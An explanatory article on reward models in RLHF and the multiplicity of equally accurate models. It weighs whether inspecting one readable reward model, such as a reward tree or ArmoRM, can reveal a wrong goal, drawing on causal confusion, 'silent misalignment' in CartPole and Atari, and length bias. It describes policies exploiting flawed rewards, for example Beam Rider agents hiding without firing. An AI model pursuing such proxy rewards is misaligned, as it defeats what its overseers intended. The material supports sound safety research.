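# Many equally accurate reward models and the limits of inspecting just one

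## Reward models, preference data and what it means to fit equally well

A reward model is a learned function that scores another AI system's outputs, such as answers to questions or the movements of a simulated robot. Developers use one when people can recognise good behaviour but can't write down a formula for it. People compare pairs of outputs, and a training algorithm fits the reward model to their choices. Developers then train a second system, called the policy, to score highly on the reward model. The best-known use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which helped turn text predictors into assistants such as ChatGPT.

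A policy trained on a wrong reward model learns to pursue the wrong goal. Most reward models are large neural networks, and nobody can see what one rewards just by looking inside it. Some researchers build reward models small enough to read, such as reward trees (decision trees whose leaves hold reward values), so that a person can catch a wrong goal before any policy trains on it. But many different models often fit the same comparisons equally well, and those models can reward different things on inputs that nobody compared. Researchers disagree about how much a person learns by reading just one of them.

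### From comparisons to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard method for training a reward model. Developers start with a language model that already follows instructions. They show annotators a prompt with two answers and record which one each annotator prefers. These records are the preference data. Sometimes developers use another language model in place of the annotators. They then take a language model, add a small layer that turns its final internal state into a single number, and train it to give preferred answers higher numbers than rejected ones.

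Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how people's choices relate to scores. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the chance that a person prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Training minimises the average log loss, which for one comparison is

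$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.693 when the two answers tie, 0.313 when the preferred answer scores 1 higher, and 1.313 when it scores 1 lower. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no predicted choice. Even unlimited comparisons therefore cannot determine that constant, but this is harmless because the constant doesn't affect how the answers are ranked.

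Once developers have a reward model, they can sample several answers and keep the one with the highest score, or they can train the policy by reinforcement learning. In the second case they usually add a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use the standard result for what the ideal trained policy then looks like:

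$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, π_ref is the starting policy and β is the strength of the penalty. Training multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. When β is 0.5, one extra unit of reward multiplies an answer's odds relative to another answer by about 7.4.

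Developers usually measure a reward model by its accuracy, which is how often it gives the preferred answer the higher score on comparisons kept out of training. Public benchmarks do much the same with curated sets of answers. *RewardBench 2* (2025) also used each reward model to choose among sampled answers on other tasks, and found a correlation of 0.87 between the model's average benchmark score and the average quality of its choices. Accuracy therefore helps show which reward models are better overall. But it describes a fixed set of pairs, and it records only which answer scored higher, not by how much. Two models can rank every pair alike and still produce different policies, because the formula above depends on the size of the score gaps.

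### Ten comparisons and two rules

Suppose an annotator compares ten pairs of answers to factual questions. In each pair, one answer is correct and the other is wrong, and one is longer than the other. The annotator prefers a correct, longer answer in eight pairs, a correct but shorter answer in another, and a wrong but longer answer in the last, perhaps because they were in a hurry and mistook detail for accuracy.

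One candidate reward model, "reward correctness", gives 1 point to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one. Another, "reward length", gives 1 point to a long answer and 0 to a short one. The table shows the preferred answer's score minus the other answer's score under each model, with the log loss in brackets.

| Preferred answer | Pairs | "Reward correctness" | "Reward length" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and longer | 8 | +1 (0.313) | +1 (0.313) |
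| Correct but shorter | 1 | +1 (0.313) | −1 (1.313) |
| Longer but wrong | 1 | −1 (1.313) | +1 (0.313) |
| Accuracy | 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Mean log loss | 10 | 0.413 | 0.413 |

Each rule's mean loss is (9 × 0.313 + 1.313) / 10. Rescaling the points doesn't break the tie, because both rules do best with a gap of about 2.2, where the predicted chance matches the observed 90% and the loss falls to 0.325. A bigger sample with the same proportions doesn't break it either. With a thousand comparisons, each rule gets 900 right.

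The rules disagree on two of the ten pairs. Both pairs set a long wrong answer against a short correct one, and the annotator sided with each rule once. During training, a policy that optimises "reward length" can raise its score by padding any answer, and the rules disagree whenever it makes a wrong answer longer than the correct one it is compared with. If the starting policy is equally likely to give the long wrong answer or the short correct one, and β is still 0.5, the trained policy gives the correct answer about 88% of the time under "reward correctness" and about 12% of the time under "reward length".

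A real reward model can combine features instead of picking one. With a weight of 3 on correctness and 2.8 on length, the mean loss drops to 0.142. Swapping the weights gives the same loss, and both models get 9 of 10 preferences right. Both fit far better than the single-feature rules, and their weights are nearly the same, but the first ranks every short correct answer above every long wrong one, while the second does the reverse.

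The numbers are invented, but the concern about length is real. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) includes length among several attributes that "predict labels without tracking response quality". Lamparth and colleagues describe a recurring finding that reward correlates with length, which leads to wordier policies. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measured how strongly surface features such as verbosity, structure and jargon correlate with preference. The average correlation was +0.36 with the choices of trained reward models and −0.12 with people's choices, so the models had learned to reward features that people, if anything, slightly disliked.

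### The set of good models

Statisticians met this problem long before RLHF. Breiman (2001) named it the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses tell different stories about the same incident. In Breiman's simplest example, an analyst wants to choose the best five of 30 variables for a regression. There are about 140,000 possible choices, and usually many of them have an error within 1% of the lowest but lead to different conclusions about which variables matter. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. Removing 2–3% of the training data could also produce quite different decision trees. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, points out that an analyst who has many equally good models cannot determine which of them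 generated the data.

Later researchers turned the observation into a definition. Choose a class of models F, a loss L and a tolerance ε of zero or more. The set of good models, or Rashomon set, contains every model in the class whose loss is within ε of the best:

$$\mathcal{R}_\epsilon = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L^* + \epsilon \}$$

where L* is the lowest loss in the class. Versions differ in the details. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, compute the loss on held-out data, while *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) uses training data. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) the yardstick is a reference model fixed in advance, such as a flowchart that a hospital already uses.

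These choices determine which models belong to the set. If the class contains only the two single-feature rules from the example, both belong even at a tolerance of zero. If it also contains weighted sums and the tolerance is 0.05, the set excludes the single-feature rules but includes the two nearly identical models with weights of 3 and 2.8. If accuracy replaces log loss, all four models tie at 9 of 10, the most any weighted sum of the two features can reach.

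Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) argue in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* that a slightly higher error on the training data is not a good reason to rule out a model, because that model may perform better in use. They suggest setting the tolerance for such differences from the statistical uncertainty in performance. For a reward model with 75% accuracy on 1,000 held-out comparisons, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, so a model that scores one point lower is not clearly worse.

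Good models can differ in their answers or in how they reach them. Differences in their answers on the same individual inputs are called predictive multiplicity. Marx and colleagues measured it on ProPublica's COMPAS data, which concern predictions of whether defendants will reoffend. One competing model was only 1% less accurate than the best and contradicted it on over 17% of individuals. For 44% of people, the prediction depended on which of the competing models was used. Marx and colleagues also proved that, on the data, the share of cases where a competitor contradicts the baseline is at most twice the baseline's error rate plus the tolerance. With an error rate of one in ten and no tolerance, the limit is two in ten, which the correctness and length rules reach exactly. At 75% accuracy, again with no tolerance, the limit is half of all pairs.

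Structural multiplicity means that good models reach similar answers by different rules, features or internal mechanisms. *Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) calls this procedural multiplicity and mentions two credit-scoring models with identical predictions on every data point, where gender explained one model's decisions and income and tax payments explained the other's. Black and colleagues point out that models with different decision boundaries must disagree on some possible input, but nobody will see the disagreement if the data contain no such input. A structural difference that doesn't affect predictions on the test set can therefore affect them later.

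None of these quantities can reliably stand in for the others. Apicella and colleagues trained pools of 100 neural networks on each of five datasets, varying one source of randomness at a time. Changing the initial weights often produced fewer good models than changing the order of the training data, but the good models it did produce disagreed more in their predictions. The number of good models is therefore a poor guide to how much the choice among them matters.

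### When the inputs change

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data but may behave differently on other kinds of data. In one experiment, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier at the time, changing only the random seed, the arbitrary number that fixes the starting weights and other chance elements of training. On ordinary test images the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy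 on the pixelated ones.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from the more familiar failure in which the training data favour the wrong answer. If the annotator in the ten comparisons had picked the long wrong answer both times, "reward length" would have fitted all ten pairs and "reward correctness" only eight. The best-fitting model would have been bad, and anyone who inspected it could have noticed. When the two rules tie, something arbitrary, such as the seed, determines whether the procedure returns the good one or the bad one.

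For reward models, the change of inputs (distribution shift) comes partly from training the policy. The policy moves towards whatever scores highly, and may end up producing answers quite unlike those the annotators compared. Suppose developers edit a reward model to remove a bias towards length. The edit may work, push the policy towards some other bias, or overcorrect and make the policy worse. Lamparth and colleagues proved that all three outcomes can produce identical scores on a fixed evaluation set, even if the evaluators know the true reward. Testing on the policy's own outputs while tracking several possible biases does distinguish them.

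### What an inspector might want to claim

Someone who reads a reward model and finds nothing wrong might want to draw any of three conclusions, and each needs different support.

The most modest claim is that this frozen model contains no harmful rule. The claim is about one model, so the existence of others that fit equally well doesn't count against it. But the inspector has to understand what each rule will do on the inputs a policy will reach, and developers have to use that exact model. An inspector would immediately see the problem with a model whose rule is "reward length", but might well miss it in a model with weights of 2.8 on correctness and 3 on length.

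Saying that this model captures what people want is a bigger step, because the ten comparisons support "reward correctness" no better than "reward length". An inspector who approves of the first rule is relying on outside knowledge that people who ask factual questions want true answers. That is reasonable here, but outside knowledge helps less with a rule about which the inspector has no prior opinion.

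Another claim is that a model retrained on the same data would be equally sound. This claim is about the training procedure, and it matters to developers who want to retrain without repeating the inspection each time. It is false in the example, because a procedure that breaks the tie at random could return "reward correctness" in one run and "reward length" in the next.

There are three positions on which of these claims an inspection can support. The first is that inspecting a single readable reward model is a worthwhile safeguard. The second is that inspecting one model shows little when many fit equally well. The third is that many of the differences between those models do not matter.

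## The case for inspecting one readable reward model

The main argument for inspecting a single reward model is that developers train the policy on that particular model. Other models may fit the same comparisons just as well, but they don't influence what the policy learns because they never score its outputs. If the inspector finds that the model rewards padding, that is just as serious a problem even if "reward correctness" would have fitted the ten comparisons equally well. If anything, the alternative is good news, since it means a better rule is consistent with the data.

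The argument for inspecting one readable reward model is strongest when the inspector finds a bad rule. One such rule is enough to reject the model, regardless of how many other equally accurate models exist or what they reward.

A readable reward model can also be inspected before any policy is trained on it. When the reward model is an opaque neural network, the usual way to discover a bad goal is to train a policy on it and watch how the policy behaves. That takes a full training run, and watching is risky if the policy controls a vehicle. The policy may also behave well until its surroundings change, in which case watching it before then won't reveal the bad goal. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, add that a policy depends on the body and surroundings it learned in, whereas someone who understands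 the reward can work out what an agent would aim for in a different body or different surroundings.

A readable reward model could also help in training pilots. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning*, point out that expert jet pilots recognise good handling but can't always say what makes it good. A readable model of their preferences could be used to score a trainee's flight and explain the score.

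All this assumes that a reward model can be small enough to read and still good enough to train on. Much of the work on that question has used trees.

### Growing a tree from comparisons

A reward tree sorts each moment of an agent's behaviour with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the distance to the goal is at least 1.16 units. Each series of answers ends at a leaf, which holds a reward. The rewards over a whole run, or trajectory, add up to its return. Bewley and Lecue (2022) were the first to learn such trees from human preferences, in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*.

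The tree is hard to train because people compare whole trajectories, while it has to reward single steps. Its yes-or-no questions also have no slope for gradient descent to follow, so developers can't train it the way they train a neural network. Bewley and Lecue therefore split the job into stages, and Bewley, Lawry and colleagues later refined these in *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022).

The algorithm first estimates a return for each trajectory, choosing the values that best fit the recorded preferences. For this step, Bewley and Lecue used Thurstone's model, which resembles Bradley-Terry but uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one. They had found that a single mistaken label could drastically reorder the trajectories under Bradley-Terry. Bewley and colleagues went back to Bradley-Terry, rescaled the estimates, and found that the choice of model made little difference to the result.

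Next come the leaf rewards. If trajectory i has estimated return g_i and lasts T_i steps, the algorithm credits each of its steps with an equal share, g_i/T_i. A leaf's reward is the average share of the steps that land in it:

$$r_\ell = \frac{\sum_i n_{i\ell}\,(g_i/T_i)}{\sum_i n_{i\ell}}$$

where n_iℓ is the number of steps that trajectory i spends in leaf ℓ. Suppose there are two trajectories of ten steps each, with estimated returns of 10 and 0. If a leaf holds six steps from the good trajectory and two from the bad one, its reward is 6/8, or 0.75. A leaf with the remaining four good steps and eight bad ones gets 4/12, or 0.33.

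The tree starts as a single leaf and grows by splitting. At each step the algorithm tries every leaf, feature and threshold, and keeps the best split. For Bewley and Lecue, this was the split that most reduced the spread of the credited shares within leaves, which is the standard rule for regression trees. Bewley and colleagues instead chose the split that most reduced the number of preferences the tree predicted wrongly. Once the tree reaches its size limit or, in the later version, no split helps, the algorithm prunes it by merging leaves one pair at a time. It then picks the tree from this sequence with the lowest total of error plus a penalty for each leaf.

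### What people found by reading these trees

Bewley and Lecue tried the method on four simulated tasks, using about 600 comparisons for each, or roughly an hour of a person's time. When a program that knew the true reward made the comparisons, the resulting policies matched or nearly matched a policy trained on the true reward. With comparisons from 62 human participants, the method worked on two tasks, landing a spacecraft and balancing a pendulum, but failed on the other two.

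One of the failures was RoboCar, in which a car has to drive to a goal. The policy sometimes reached the goal and sometimes made no move towards it. The tree showed why. Its first two questions rewarded being near the goal, as they should. Its other questions penalised leaving a narrow lane straight ahead of the starting position and, inside that lane, rewarded facing away from the goal. The car always started facing right, so most of the successful trajectories in the data came from cars that had driven forward, and the tree gave some of the credit for their success to staying in the lane. Researchers call this causal confusion. Late in training, one episode in which the car drove straight ahead with the goal behind it still ranked in the top 10% by learned reward.

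This shows that a tree can explain a failure, but Bewley and Lecue looked for the cause after they had seen the policy fail. It is weaker evidence that a reader would have caught the fault beforehand, although a rule that rewards facing away from the goal is easy to notice.

The landing task shows how reading a reward tree can lead to a repair. In a run where one person gave feedback while the policy was learning, the tree rewarded being close to the ground at any speed, and the spacecraft crashed. Bewley and Lecue had stopped updating the reward after 100 episodes. They reran the task with the same number of comparisons spread over more of the training. The new tree rewarded slow descent and penalised falling faster than 0.55 units, and the landings became softer.

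Bewley and colleagues then moved to harder tasks, in which a simulated jet follows another aircraft, chases it, or lands. The trees could split on any of 30 features chosen with the help of aerospace engineers. A program used the true reward to make 1,000 comparisons among 200 trajectories. The researchers measured regret on a scale where 0 matches a policy with the true reward and 1 matches a random policy. Over ten repeats, policies trained on neural network reward models had a median regret close to 0 on all three tasks. Policies trained on trees whose splits were chosen to reduce wrongly predicted preferences had medians of 0.12, 0.04 and 0.05, and these trees had around 20 leaves. With either kind of model, performance did not fall much until more than about a fifth of the comparisons were wrong.

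That is a modest drawback for a reward that fits on a page. The researchers closely read a 17-leaf tree for the chase task. The true reward was based on the jet staying 20 units from its target, keeping it in view, flying upright and never dropping below an altitude of 50. The tree included the exact altitude limit, and the policy broke it in only 8 of 500 flights. The tree missed the ideal distance because none of its tests used a distance below 43.3. One leaf gave a high reward for being more than 73 units away, which makes no sense for a chase. The researchers traced that leaf to a single timestep in the eighth-best trajectory in the data. They could not have traced the error so directly in a neural network.

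Bewley and colleagues could compare the tree with the formula for the true reward, which a real inspector would not have. A pilot might object to a leaf that rewards hanging back, but would have to know the right following distance to notice that the tree had missed it. The tree was also the best of the ten for its task, so it is weak evidence of how an average one reads.

### Trees that learn like neural networks

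These trees need predefined features, such as altitude or distance, so they can't be used for tasks where the input is an image. To address this limitation, Kalra and Brown made the tree differentiable, so that gradient descent can train all of it at once on the Bradley-Terry loss.

Their trees replace each yes-or-no question with a probability. At node i, an input x goes left with probability

$$p_i(x) = \sigma\big(k\,(x \cdot w_i + b_i)\big)$$

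where the weights w_i and the offset b_i are learned and k controls how sharp the decision is. For video game images, Kalra and Brown put a small image-processing layer in front of this formula. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives P^ℓ(x), the probability that x reaches leaf ℓ.

They tried two kinds of leaf. For a class leaf, the user lists the allowed rewards, such as 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the leaf learns a probability for each. For an interpolation leaf, the user gives only a minimum and a maximum, and the leaf learns a mixture of the two. In both cases the soft reward is an average over the whole tree:

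$$r(x) = \sum_\ell P^\ell(x)\,\big(Q^\ell \cdot R\big)$$

where R is the list of allowed rewards, or the minimum and maximum, and Q^ℓ holds the weights that leaf ℓ puts on them.

The alternative is to follow only the most probable path and use the reward at its end. Suppose a tree has one decision node and two leaves, worth 1 and 0. An input that goes left to the first leaf with probability 0.7 has a soft reward of 0.7 and a single-path reward of 1. The single-path version is easier to read because a person can trace each reward to a few decisions. The soft version averages all the leaves, weighted by their probabilities, which makes each reward harder to trace but gives the policy a smoother signal to learn from.

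Kalra and Brown's nodes are harder to read than Bewley and Lecue's because each one weighs all the input features together instead of comparing a single feature to a threshold. With only two features, Kalra and Brown could map where each node sends inputs. With image inputs, they sorted the images by their probability of going left and looked at those with the highest and lowest probabilities.

### A wrong goal that behaves well

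Kalra and Brown's clearest result comes from CartPole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole while moving along a track. The true reward was 1 for each step in which the pole stayed within 12 degrees of upright and the cart stayed within 2.4 units of the centre, and 0 otherwise. A random policy generated the trajectories, and a program compared 2,000 pairs of them by true reward. The pole nearly always fell long before the cart got near the edge, so the cart's position rarely decided a comparison.

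The researchers trained a tree with three nodes and four leaves, then trained policies on it and scored them by the true reward over 200 steps. They also trained policies on a neural network reward model fitted to the same data. They ran everything once from the usual starting position and again with the cart starting at the edge of the allowed range.

| Reward used to train the policy | Usual start | Start at the edge |
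|---|---|---|
| Tree, single path | 200.0 | 7.7 |
| Tree, soft | 190.9 | 8.8 |
| Neural network | 156.3 | 20.7 |
| True reward | 200.0 | 172.0 |

The policy trained on the single-path tree performed perfectly from the usual start, so watching it there would not have shown that anything was wrong. But the maps of the tree's three nodes showed that it sorted almost entirely by the angle of the pole, with no clear boundary at the limits of the track. The tree had learned to reward keeping the pole up and ignored the cart's position. Kalra and Brown call this silent misalignment, meaning that the learned reward is wrong but the policy it produces still behaves well in the training setting.

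The neural network had much the same fault. Its average at the edge is higher than the trees', but the average of the middle half of its results is 8.8, about the same as theirs. Someone could see the fault in the tree before training any policy, while the network's fault showed only when the researchers trained a policy and moved the cart.

This is the best evidence for inspecting one readable reward model, but the reader had to spot an omission. To notice that the tree ignores the cart's position, a reader must already know that the position matters. Kalra and Brown knew because they had written the true reward. Anyone who understood the CartPole task would probably have asked about the position too, since there are only two inputs and the tree uses one of them. With thirty inputs, or an image, a missing rule is much easier to overlook.

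### Bricks and yellow flashes

Kalra and Brown also tested a three-node tree on images, using a small grid where each square shows a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 and the digit is the reward. With interpolation leaves, policies trained on the tree's single-path reward earned 95.3% of the best possible return, against 99.5% for a neural network, and the maps of the nodes showed recognisable strokes of the digits. The return fell to 71.7% with class leaves, because every leaf ended up giving either 0 or 3.

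With digits from 0 to 9, the tree needed a depth of four, or 15 nodes. The soft reward nearly matched the neural network, at 97.3% against 97.7%, while the single-path reward fell to 92.9%. The single-path reward also agreed with only 82% of held-out comparisons, compared with 91% for the soft reward. Kalra and Brown could make out some patterns in this tree but found it hard to say exactly how it sorted the digits, so the tree had lost much of the readability that was the reason for using it.

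Kalra and Brown finished with two Atari games. In Breakout, the player hits a ball at a wall of bricks and scores each time a brick breaks. The tree sorted screens by how many bricks were missing, and they found no sign that it detected the ball hitting one. Missing bricks are a by-product of good play, so this is another silent misalignment. A policy that could start from a half-empty wall would collect the reward without doing anything.

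In Beam Rider the player shoots enemy ships, and the screen flashes yellow when one blows up. The tree gave a reward of 1 to screens where a shot was about to land and 0 to screens where it had just landed. Kalra and Brown found that the screen also flashes yellow when the player loses a life, so the tree had apparently learned to treat the flash as a bad sign. Policies trained on the tree moved to one side of the screen and stayed alive without firing. Policies trained on T-REX, an opaque neural network reward model, did the same. Here too, the problem was visible in the tree before any policy was trained.

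The researchers noticed that some leaves in these trees never received any input. They retrained each tree with a routing penalty, which is lowest when a node sends half of its inputs each way on average. The new trees used more leaves, but the Breakout tree still rewarded missing bricks and the Beam Rider tree still misread the flash. Performance improved in one game and worsened in the other. The table gives the mean game score, with the average of the middle half of the results in brackets.

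| Reward used to train the policy | Breakout | Beam Rider |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, no penalty | 20.2 (12.8) | 237.2 (94.9) |
| Single path, no penalty | 50.0 (16.6) | 189.4 (64.1) |
| Soft, with penalty | 83.5 (29.3) | 39.9 (30.2) |
| Single path, with penalty | 51.5 (15.0) | 107.6 (7.6) |
| T-REX neural network | 58.3 (48.9) | 323.1 (254.9) |

The scores vary so much from run to run that the bracketed figures are safer to rely on, and by those figures the neural network scores clearly higher in both games. The best tree for each game used the soft reward.

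That last detail complicates the argument this section began with, because developers who read the most probable paths and then train the policy on the soft reward are not using quite the model they inspected. They can avoid this by training on the single-path reward, but in these games that would produce a worse policy. Kalra and Brown suspect that the single-path reward is too sparse, meaning that it gives the policy useful feedback too rarely.

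### What the ten seeds measure

Kalra and Brown report their CartPole and Atari results over ten random seeds. These seeds are ten runs of policy training on the same learned reward, not ten separately learned trees.

For a claim about one frozen model, this is the right thing to repeat. It shows that policies trained on the CartPole tree reliably fail at the edge of the track. But it doesn't show how often a new tree, learned from the same 2,000 comparisons, would ignore the cart's position. Most of them probably would, since position rarely mattered in the data, but nobody checked. The closest check is the pair of trees for each Atari game, one with the penalty and one without, and two trees is a very small sample.

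Each of Bewley and colleagues' ten repeats learned its own reward model. The best tree for the "following" task had a regret of 0.06, half the median of 0.12. So developers who have read and approved one tree shouldn't assume that the next will be as good. This is a separate issue from whether a learned tree keeps the same questions when its data change slightly.

### Readable reward models for language

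All the trees so far score physical movements or simple pictures. Text is harder to score because nobody can write down a short list of measurements that captures whether an answer is good. The usual solution is to have a large neural network rate each answer on a few named qualities, and to make only the final step readable.

Li (2025) built a reward model of this kind by retraining the last layer of an existing 27-billion-parameter reward model to predict five ratings: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The ratings came from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people score answers from 0 to 4 on each quality. A three-level decision tree then compares the predicted ratings of two answers, starting with the difference in helpfulness, and gives the probability that a person would prefer the first. When Li published the model in January 2025, it scored 95.4 on the original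 RewardBench benchmark, higher than any other model in Li's comparison. The model it was built on scored 94.3. Making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy, although it did in the Atari games.

But this tree shows only how it combines the ratings, not how the 27-billion-parameter network produces them. If the network gave longer answers higher helpfulness ratings, the tree would look the same, and it would seem to reward helpfulness while partly rewarding length.

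Li's trees are more informative when people supply the ratings. Li had a range of language models choose between pairs of HelpSteer2 answers, then fitted a small tree to each model's choices using the human ratings as inputs. The tree for GPT-4o closely resembled the one for human annotators, with helpfulness first and correctness next. The tree for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, had verbosity first. This result gives developers good reason to reconsider using that model in place of human annotators.

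Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, had taken a similar approach with a model called ArmoRM. It has 19 outputs, or heads, each trained to predict one kind of rating, such as truthfulness, code readability or safety, from one of eight datasets. A second, smaller network sets each head's weight based on the prompt, so safety can count for more in a request that looks dangerous than in a maths problem. The final score is the weighted sum of the heads' outputs.

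The attraction is that people can see the weights and change them. Wang and colleagues give the example of a score that turns out to be 40% helpfulness and 60% length, which developers could reset to 100% helpfulness. They had to deal with a version of this themselves, because most of the heads rose with verbosity. Their remedy was to subtract a multiple of the verbosity head from each of the others:

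$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbosity}}$$

In ArmoRM, each λ_i is chosen so that the corrected head has no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. This does not guarantee that the correlation will also be zero on the answers a trained policy produces. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the conventional reward model it was built from.

More recently, *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) added four readable features to a network that processes text: the answer's length, its toxicity, whether it is a refusal, and how closely it matches the prompt. On HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, the best model's accuracy rose from 72% to 83%. Adding only toxicity raised it to 78%, and adding only length raised it to 75%. A reader can look up how much weight the model gives each feature, but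 the network that processes the text is still opaque, and the features interact with it.

*Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* reports that, in six widely used preference datasets, between five and ten concepts that can be put in plain words account for much of the preference signal. One example is a tendency to favour answers with several paragraphs and headings. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, also use sparse autoencoders to discover such concepts without guessing them beforehand. If a handful of concepts carry most of the signal, a small model built on them might be fully readable. Both papers explain preference data, though, so they don't show which of the concepts a particular reward model has learned.

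### Whether the labels can be trusted

Models like Li's and ArmoRM are readable only if their labels are accurate. A label such as "helpfulness" records what developers trained a head to predict, but the head may respond to something else. If so, an inspector could read and approve the whole model and still miss the fault.

An audit of ArmoRM tested each head separately by checking whether it gave the higher score to the answer people had preferred in each pair. To pass, a head had to be right at least 65% of the time, by a clear and statistically significant margin. On 800 pairs from HH-RLHF, only 1 of the 19 heads passed, and the helpfulness head was right 43% of the time, worse than chance. However, 17 heads passed on RewardBench and 18 passed on pairs from HelpSteer2, where the only head to fail was the one that had passed on HH-RLHF.

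The first result makes the problem look worse than it is. Three other heads scored between 57% and 61% on HH-RLHF, which is too far above 50% to be luck with 800 pairs, so more than one head did better than chance. The model also combines the heads' scores using a weighting network that Wang and colleagues trained partly on HH-RLHF, and the combined score can be good even where most heads are poor guides by themselves.

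More importantly, a head can measure what its label names without predicting what people prefer. A head that measured verbosity perfectly would do badly on any dataset where people liked shorter answers. To test the labels, the audit used HelpSteer2's human ratings to find pairs that differed by at least two points on one quality and by no more than one point on the others. The verbosity and complexity labels seem accurate on this test. The verbosity head, which had been right on 39% of the HH-RLHF pairs, was right on 95% of the pairs chosen to differ in verbosity. The complexity head went from 38% to 86%, although the second figure comes from only 35 pairs.

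The helpfulness head did less well, at 67%. Four heads with other labels predicted the helpfulness pairs slightly better, though with 200 pairs a gap of four or five points could be chance. HelpSteer2 was also a favorable test for these heads, because Wang and colleagues had trained them on ratings of the same five qualities from its predecessor, HelpSteer. The audit also used some names, such as "engagement" and "depth", that don't appear in Wang and colleagues' list of the 19 heads, so its results for individual heads are most reliable where the names match.

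The heads therefore seem most trustworthy for qualities that are easy to define, such as verbosity, and less so for the broad ones that people care about most. The first split in Li's tree is on helpfulness. The tree is a different model with its own ratings, so anyone who wants to rely on reading it would first have to run the same kind of test on its helpfulness score.

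## The case that one inspection shows little when many models fit

The argument against relying on one inspection is that a reader can learn what a particular model rewards without learning what people want. Many models fit the comparisons about equally well, so something besides the comparisons determined which one the developers ended up with, perhaps a random seed or a default setting. The rule the inspector finds therefore reflects that factor as well as the annotators' preferences, and the rule alone doesn't show which parts came from which.

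Breiman raised the same problem for statistics in general. Marx and colleagues conclude from it that nobody should use one model's explanation to infer anything about the process that produced the data until they have ruled out multiplicity. For a reward model, that process is human judgement.

### How much the data leave open

Marx and colleagues use two measures of how much the choice of model matters. Both start from a baseline model h₀, usually the one the developers would deploy, and the set S of good models. Discrepancy is the largest share of cases on which any one competitor contradicts the baseline. Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one competitor does:

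$$\text{discrepancy} = \max_{h \in S} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[h(x_i) \neq h_0(x_i)], \qquad \text{ambiguity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{h \in S} \mathbb{1}[h(x_i) \neq h_0(x_i)]$$

In the COMPAS data, discrepancy was 17% and ambiguity 44%.

Discrepancy and ambiguity can differ widely. Marx and colleagues give an example with 100 cases and two yes-or-no features, where the right answer is "yes" when exactly one feature is present. Each of the four combinations of features has 25 cases. No linear rule can get all four combinations right, but four different linear rules each get three right and fail on a different one, so each is 75% accurate. Any two of these rules disagree on half the cases, so discrepancy is 50%. Ambiguity is 100%, because the answer to every case depends on which rule the developers pick.

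Across eight real datasets on reoffending and missed court dates, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53% with a tolerance of one percentage point. Multiplicity can therefore be a minor problem or a severe one, and developers have to measure it to find out which.

These measures count a contradiction only when the answer flips. Because a reward model also gives probabilities, the version in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) may fit better. It counts a case when switching to a competing model changes the probability by at least a chosen amount. For a short correct answer and a long wrong one, "reward correctness" gives a 73% chance that a person prefers the correct answer, and "reward length" gives 27%. The two weighted models, with weights of 3 and 2.8 in one order or the other, give 55% and 45%. With a threshold of 20 percentage points, only the single-feature pair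 conflicts of these two pairs.

Whether the smaller difference matters depends on how developers use the scores. A policy trained with β at 0.5, starting from even odds, gives the correct answer about 60% of the time under one weighted model and 40% under the other. If developers instead keep only the higher-scoring answer, they get opposite answers from the two models every time.

### Where the choice comes from

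Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, reviewed 80 papers on the subject and sorted developers' choices into three types by how much the developers know about their effects, though most real choices mix all three. Intentional choices aim at a known effect, such as choosing a small decision tree because people can read it. Conventional choices follow habit, such as copying a popular setting without checking that it suits the task. Arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, have effects that nobody can predict before training.

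A decision tree's properties can look equally deliberate whether its developers chose them or they arose by chance. Developers who wanted a shallow tree can explain why it is shallow, but if the tree rewards length because the random seed was 7 instead of 8, they have no reason to give.

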